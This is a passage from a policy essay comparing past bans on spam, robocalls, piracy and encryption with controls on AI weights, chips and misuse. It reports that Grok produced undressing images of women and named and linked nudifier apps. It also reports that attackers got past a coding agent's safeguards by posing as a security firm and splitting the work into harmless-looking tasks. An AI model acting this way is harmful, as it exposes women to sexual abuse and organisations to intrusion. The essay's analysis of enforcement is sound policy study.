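The largest measured drop followed one company's decision. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking xAI's Grok to undress the women. xAI limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added further safeguards on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted about 428,000 posts asking to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November and the end of March. Only 33,000 of these came in February and 15,000 in March,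 and Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

News coverage peaked in January too, so some users would probably have lost interest anyway. Others looked for different apps. Patane found that X users asked Grok which app had made an altered picture, and Grok named nudifiers and linked to them. Grok refused when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked it directly for a list of such apps, so the safeguard evidently worked in one setting but not in another.

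xAI could act quickly because Grok is a hosted model, which its provider can change for everyone at once or withdraw altogether. The two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 took offline came back only on 1 July. The order concerned foreign access rather than misuse, but no spam or robocall enforcer has ever been able to stop a whole category of conduct with one letter. The cost was equally broad, since millions of people who had done nothing wrong could have found themselves without a tool they relied on.

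Providers routinely use the narrower power to close accounts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and covert influence campaigns. It said the users in one network, which it exposed in February 2025, wrote in Chinese, kept mainland Chinese business hours, and wanted help with software for monitoring protests on social media.

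Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it described a spying campaign that it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. They had pretended to work for a security firm and split the job into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating, closed accounts as it identified them, and warned the targets.

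Judging by these cases, attribution seems much easier for AI providers than it was for the internet providers that tried to trace spammers. An AI provider has the whole conversation, the payment details and the network addresses. It also needs less proof, because it can close an account once it is satisfied that the user broke its terms, even if it doesn't know the user's real name.

Naming a government as responsible is a much stronger claim, and outsiders have mostly had to trust the companies on it. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's November report had too little technical detail for them to check.

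The reports also cover only people the companies caught and chose to write about. Nobody outside the companies knows how many others went unnoticed, so outsiders can't calculate the leak rate. A banned user can also open another account. Anthropic linked 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI developers, which suggests how easy this can be for a determined organisation.

### Models on people's own computers

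None of these powers works on an open-weight model after someone has downloaded it, because the release can't be undone and users can bypass the model's safeguards. Mantzarlis found at least two nudifiers that sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The sites still have addresses, customers and payment intermediaries, so the measures against hosts and app stores apply to them whichever model they use. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also describes users of the anonymous forum 4chan who make the images entirely on their own machines with free software. Platform rules and payment blocks have almost no effect on these users, because they need no host or payment company.

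Running a model at home takes some skill and suitable hardware, which is presumably why tens of millions of people use websites instead. But people with the skill also share what they make. Researchers have counted nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons that adapt an image model to reproduce a particular person, most of them on public marketplaces. One large marketplace, Civitai, banned add-ons depicting real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, and users moved thousands of them to another site, much as pirated films reappear elsewhere when one site closes.

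Köver explains that under EU rules, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes the provider of a new system and is liable for it. This answers an objection from AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy group, that making the original developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies. The rule is fair, but it helps only when a regulator can find the person who made the change, which is feasible for a business with a website but very difficult for an anonymous forum user.

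### Punishing the act or regulating the provider

Existing law already forbids most of the harm people do with AI. *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure* (Arnold and Musser, 2023) gives the example of job discrimination. US regulators presume discrimination if any protected group passes a selection process at less than 80 percent of another group's rate, whether a manager or a program did the selecting. Laws against fraud, extortion and harassment likewise apply whether or not the offender uses AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) adds that a general-purpose model can write children's stories or legal documents, so rules based on its size or computing power do little to target any particular harm. The paper favors regulating uses and effects instead.

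Such laws leave honest users alone and don't become outdated easily. They also suit deepfakes better than the history of spam would suggest, because the offender often knows the victim. Many requests on forums are for deepfakes of girlfriends, former partners, cousins or classmates. These offenders live within reach of a local court and have reputations to lose, so the chance of punishment may be high enough to deter them, at least if they share the pictures under their own names.

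Arnold and Musser think procedure, especially who may sue, matters more than new prohibitions. They say the 1991 robocall law significantly reduced the harm, which is too generous given how many illegal calls continue. But private lawsuits did discipline companies that had money and that recipients could find. Lawsuits over harmful uses of AI would probably do the same, and would affect Grok's owner much more than a site in Belize.

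Punishment also comes after the harm. A woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude picture of her gets little from a conviction a year later, and a 48-hour removal rule gives people two days to copy it. This is the main argument for duties on providers, who can refuse the request before any picture exists. Shultz and colleagues would extend the duties to app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars, and make them liable for failing to prevent abuse. That would take new legislation in the United States, particularly after *Cox v. Sony* narrowed companies' responsibility for what their customers copy.

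A company facing a large fine will refuse more than the law requires. It may block medical images, art or the work of consenting adults, because it earns little from any one picture and risks a great deal. Requiring providers to take specific steps, such as testing their safeguards and answering complaints promptly, would create less of this pressure than holding them liable for every banned image that gets through.

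### Checking who the users are

A provider can make bans last longer by verifying its users' identities. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through its API. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a banned customer needs a new ID as well as a new email address to regain access. Criminals can buy stolen IDs, but that costs more than opening a free account.

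The sites that cause the most trouble are unlikely to run such checks. Britain has required age verification on pornographic sites since July 2025, yet only two of the 163 nudifiers accessible in the country verified that visitors were adults.

Honest users lose the most privacy from identity checks. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and an identity check attaches a legal name to those conversations. It also creates a collection of documents worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity documents of about 70,000 users from a contractor, which held them because of disputes over users' ages. People without documents would lose access, and dissidents could have good reasons not to show theirs.

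Checking only suspicious accounts would reduce this cost. Suppose a provider has a million users, 100 of whom are criminals, and its software flags 99 percent of the criminals and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 criminals and about 1,000 honest people, so only

99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9 percent

of the flagged users would be criminals. Banning them all would be unjust, but asking them for identification would spare the other 999,000 users. The provider would still have to scan everybody's conversations to decide whom to ask, and some honest users who object to that will choose an open-weight model instead.

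## Where the cases agree and where they differ

No single obstacle explains why all three older bans failed, and none applies fully to every kind of AI control. In the table, "yes" marks a main obstacle, "partly" an obstacle that affects only some offenders or some of the rules, and "no" one that has hardly mattered. The entries for AI are less certain because they are based on only a few years of experience.

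| Failure mode | Spam | Robocalls | Piracy | Weights | Compute | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders are hard to identify | Yes: one provider linked 6% of spam to a sender | Partly: carriers are traceable, some callers aren't | Partly: addresses are visible, the person may not be | Partly: publishers are known, thieves and downloaders aren't | Partly: front companies hide the buyer | Partly: providers see accounts but not home users |
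| Offenders are beyond the courts' reach | Partly: foreign servers and registrars | Partly: foreign callers, American gateways | Partly: foreign sites, local blocking | Yes: several leading publishers are Chinese | Partly: no cooperation inside China | Partly: foreign sites, local abusers |
| Outdated definition | No: Congress chose the gaps | Partly: "autodialer" aged, "artificial voice" didn't | Partly: only the 1992 recording law | Partly: copyright and export law fit badly | Yes: Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits | No: most laws describe the harm |
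| Penalties go unpaid | Yes: most spammers had little money | Yes: $6,790 collected of $208.4 million | No: most users who were sued settled | Partly: only developers with assets in reach | Partly: chip makers can pay, shell firms can't | Partly: xAI can pay, shell firms can't |
| Intermediaries profit | Partly: banks gained, mail providers lost | Yes: carriers earn money on the calls | Yes: internet providers keep their subscribers | Partly: theft hurts developers, open release helps chip sellers | Yes: sellers earn money on diverted chips | Partly: payment firms gain, AI providers risk fines |
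| Replacement is cheap | Partly: domains were cheap, bank accounts weren't | Yes: a new carrier filing costs $100 | Partly: link sites are cheap, file stores aren't | Yes, after publication | No: no equally good chip is on sale | Yes: new sites and accounts are cheap |
| One leak supplies everyone | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Published weights most resemble pirated films, and misuse most resembles robocalls. Compute has no counterpart among the older bans, because it is the only column with a "no" in both of the last two rows.

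### Scarce resources and individual offenders

Enforcers generally did better when they targeted a scarce resource than when they pursued offenders one at a time. Complaints about merchant accounts broke up the trade in counterfeit software, the closure of Megaupload raised film studios' digital revenues, and chip controls seem to have cut China's computing power considerably. Lawsuits against spammers, the FCC's fines and the record labels' 35,000 claims against file sharers had no comparable lasting effect.

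Whether a control worked depended on how scarce its targets were, not on whether they were companies. The FCC removed nearly 1,400 phone carriers from its database in August 2025, but within a year the database had grown to more than 11,000 filings.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, reach a similar conclusion about AI. They argue that courts can deal with users who are identifiable and within reach. For everyone else, control over chips and cloud computing becomes more valuable, because a few firms supply them. They also warn that measures applied so far from the harm are blunt. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which cut off every customer, is an extreme example.

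The most persistent private enforcers, such as mail providers and the maker of the counterfeited software, were losing money to spam or counterfeiting, whereas phone carriers and Nvidia earn money on business they could refuse. Export controls are the main exception, because the government has kept them going for national security. The misuse cases are mixed, since xAI had its own business to protect but no company loses sales to a nudifier.

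Outdated definitions mattered mostly to companies that try to obey the law, such as Facebook and Diamond Multimedia. Chip rules are therefore more vulnerable to outdated definitions than spam rules were, because Nvidia wanted to comply and had the engineers to design a chip just under the limit.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* argues that statutes written for one technology are brittle and that agencies, slowed by procedure, don't keep their rules up to date. It favors relying on general laws about fraud, injury and contract. The robocall law's durable phrase about artificial voices supports this argument, but the Commerce Department's quick revision of its chip definition is a counterexample to the claim about agencies. General law also has limits, because much spam was already fraud and that did little good when nobody could find the spammer.

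Most of the controls also pushed people towards workarounds. Robocallers turned to texts, drug sellers disguised their bank accounts, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad. Gomes argues that a lawful alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, keeps more people where a regulator can see them. Piracy fits his argument, because the success of site blocking also depended on legal alternatives.

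### How much leakage each control can bear

Suppose that phone companies stopped 95 percent of the 2.56 billion unwanted calls that Americans received each month in 2025. That would leave

2,560,000,000 × 0.05 = 128,000,000

calls a month. Each American would get one every two or three months instead of seven or eight a month, and almost everyone would call that a success. The calculation assumes that callers don't respond by dialling more. If they doubled their attempts, 256 million calls would get through. It also assumes that the remaining calls are no worse than the blocked ones. If the 5 percent that got through were the most convincing scams, losses would fall by much less than 95 percent.

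The same reliability is far too low for secret weights. If a developer's security stops each of 20 independent attempts at theft with 95 percent reliability, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

To bring that chance down to 5 percent, the developer would have to stop each attempt with a reliability of

0.95^(1/20) ≈ 99.7 percent

Independence is a strong assumption. If all 20 thieves depend on the same flaw, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that any of them succeeds is 5 percent. But a thief who learns from each failure will do better than the formula implies.

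Chips are different again because leaks add up slowly. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s. A company that obtained only 5 percent of them would have 1,600, and the same training run would take

90 ÷ 0.05 = 1,800 days

or almost five years. This assumes that the company can't make up the difference with other chips or by placing larger orders with smugglers.

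The actual leak seems to be larger. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. If China would otherwise have bought a fifth of the world's supply, the leak rate is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percent. A country can also concentrate its chips, and the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025 would be enough for about 20 such training runs at once. At this leak rate, chip controls can't prevent a Chinese company from training one very large model, but they do limit how many companies can do so and how many customers those companies can serve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also accepts that the controls restrict Chinese firms' computing power, but points out that they did not stop DeepSeek, partly because developers keep finding ways to use computing power more efficiently.

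In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models of the day, which need enormous clusters, and restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Chip controls are realistic for the first purpose, because hundreds of thousands of chips are hard to hide. They can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, which is eventually enough for a fixed ability. She thinks a task that once required a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

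How much leakage is tolerable also depends on who receives what leaks. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that leaks made little difference when the United States had no close technological rival, but can matter a lot now that China is a capable competitor.

### When one success is too many

Robocalls do harm roughly in proportion to their number, so a control that halves the calls prevents about half the harm. But with a rare catastrophe, people care whether it happens at all.

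Suppose that 100 people a year would try to use an AI model to make a pandemic virus, and that each of them would have a 1 percent chance of succeeding with the model's help. These figures are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works. Without any control, the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

If the provider stops 95 of the 100, the chance falls to

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5 percent

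The control has removed more than nine tenths of the risk, which is an excellent result for spam enforcement. But the chance of a disaster over ten years would still be about 40 percent, so a control can be well worth having and still be far from sufficient.

People also learn less from failures in such cases. Mail providers improved their filters by studying the spam that got through, and each mistake did little harm. Curl and Rozenshtein likewise argue that laws that respond to harm let a society learn and adjust, but that prevention is worth more when nobody can undo the harm. They add that preventive rules risk being too broad because their drafters must predict the harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* argues for restricting access to certain capabilities for this reason, but only through targeted measures.

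Even here, a control can be useful despite a leak. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* discusses the treaty that bans biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated on a large scale. The treaty still probably reduced the weapons' effect on world affairs, since governments rarely claimed to have them and scientists could not admit to working on them.

### Better and worse records elsewhere

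Spam, robocalls and piracy became standard examples of failed bans because everyone still encounters them. Someone who wanted to argue that controls work could choose biological weapons, nuclear weapons and jet engines.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who are sceptical of restricting AI models, concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make or replace. Enforcement still took decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military confrontation.

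The longest record of controls on technology with both civilian and military uses comes from the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Lind and Mastanduno (2025) are much less sure in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. In 1978, the official in charge of export controls at the US Defense Department estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to a US lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

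The Soviets also bought what they needed from firms in CoCom countries. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the advanced milling machinery to make them.

Lind and Mastanduno attribute the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that couldn't make good use of the technology it obtained. If they are right, CoCom is a poor guide to the chip controls, because Chinese companies are very good at using and improving what they get. Lind and Mastanduno also found that CoCom's list kept growing, which made enforcement harder and annoyed allies.

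Controls on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, have the worst record. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption until 1999 because it feared that criminals and foreign adversaries would use it to hide their communications. It also proposed that encryption products include a way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of a well-known encryption method, as others later did with the DVD-unscrambling program.

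US export controls on encryption failed in almost every way that a ban on copyable files can fail. American companies obeyed the rules, but foreign programmers could write their own encryption software from published research. James Lewis, in CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, recounts that foreign companies were displacing American ones, despite the Americans' early lead, until the government lifted the restrictions. American firms then outcompeted them, which suggests that the controls were a large part of the problem. Encryption later became the basis of online shopping and banking, so a successful ban would have had enormous side effects. The controls may have delayed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products, but neither Lewis nor Kapoor and Narayanan estimate the delay.

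Court rulings helped end the encryption controls, and a licensing system for model weights could face a similar challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends building free-speech protections into any such system anyway.

Lewis, a critic of export controls, lists several more failures. In the 1990s the United States restricted computers and chips above a certain speed. Ordinary products kept getting faster, so the government had to keep raising the limit, and buyers could get around it by combining slower chips. In 1999 Apple mocked the policy in an advertisement showing tanks around a "dangerous" Mac. When the United States blocked satellite exports to China, including European satellites with American parts, Europe subsidised its own suppliers. Turkey built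 a successful drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones.

The few successful controls Lewis identifies include those on designs for military jet engine parts, which covered the knowledge needed to make the parts as well as the parts themselves. The difficulty of making a replacement explains most of these cases. Controls lasted longer on things that few countries could make, such as enriched uranium and jet engines, and failed on things that other countries could make within a few years. Advanced lithography machines are clearly in the first group. AI chips are too for now, but they could join satellites in the second group if Huawei catches up. Published weights are in the second group, along with encryption.

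These cases don't give a general success rate for technology controls, because Lewis chose failures to make a point, just as the critics of AI controls chose spam. But the wider sample weakens the claim that bans as such don't work, because it includes controls that probably had substantial effects despite plenty of cheating.

### Is a delay worth having?

Many AI controls can only delay what they are meant to prevent. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train a model on private test questions, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

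Toner thinks such delays are valuable. She calls the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Defenders then know what is coming and could use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power companies improve their security. She opposes trying to contain an ability permanently, because the controls would become more invasive and less effective as its cost fell. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise expect restrictions to become less feasible as more developers build advanced models, and urge governments to invest in adaptation.

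In a current example from cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also moving their own systems to newer encryption standards, which don't share the weaknesses, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They accept the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The secrecy is useful only because it gives people time to finish a specific repair.

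How much a delay is worth depends on the speed of that repair. If defenders fix 10 percent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, the share still exposed after *t* months is 0.9^*t*:

| Delay | Share still exposed |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 66% |
| 10 months | 35% |
| 24 months | 8% |

If they fix 30 percent of what is still exposed each month, 24 percent remains exposed after four months. If nobody fixes anything, the delay only postpones the harm.

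Some repairs also create new risks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open model GLM 5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases. Defenders may therefore have very little time to get a fix installed after they publish it.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that delaying the spread of dangerous abilities helps much. They think restrictions can delay it by a few months at most, and that governments will want ever stricter rules to preserve that delay, starting with licences for each release and moving on to limits on open models and on who may use hosted ones. A single discovery that made training cheaper could make all these restrictions fail at once, and the damage would be greater if governments had relied on them instead of strengthening hospitals, schools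 and power grids. They also suspect that governments prefer restrictions because giving orders to a few companies is easier than coordinating thousands of organisations.

The June order against Anthropic illustrates the problem. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, concludes that the order was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. Anthropic did agree to additional safeguards before the government lifted the order, but the government could have negotiated those without cutting off every customer.

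The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Toner rejects permanent restrictions, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They disagree mainly about whether governments would use a delay to prepare or treat it as a substitute for preparing. A delay of a few months would clearly help with encryption, where the replacement already exists and the companies have set a deadline. Four months would achieve little against a pandemic virus unless the work had already begun, because a vaccine could take years.
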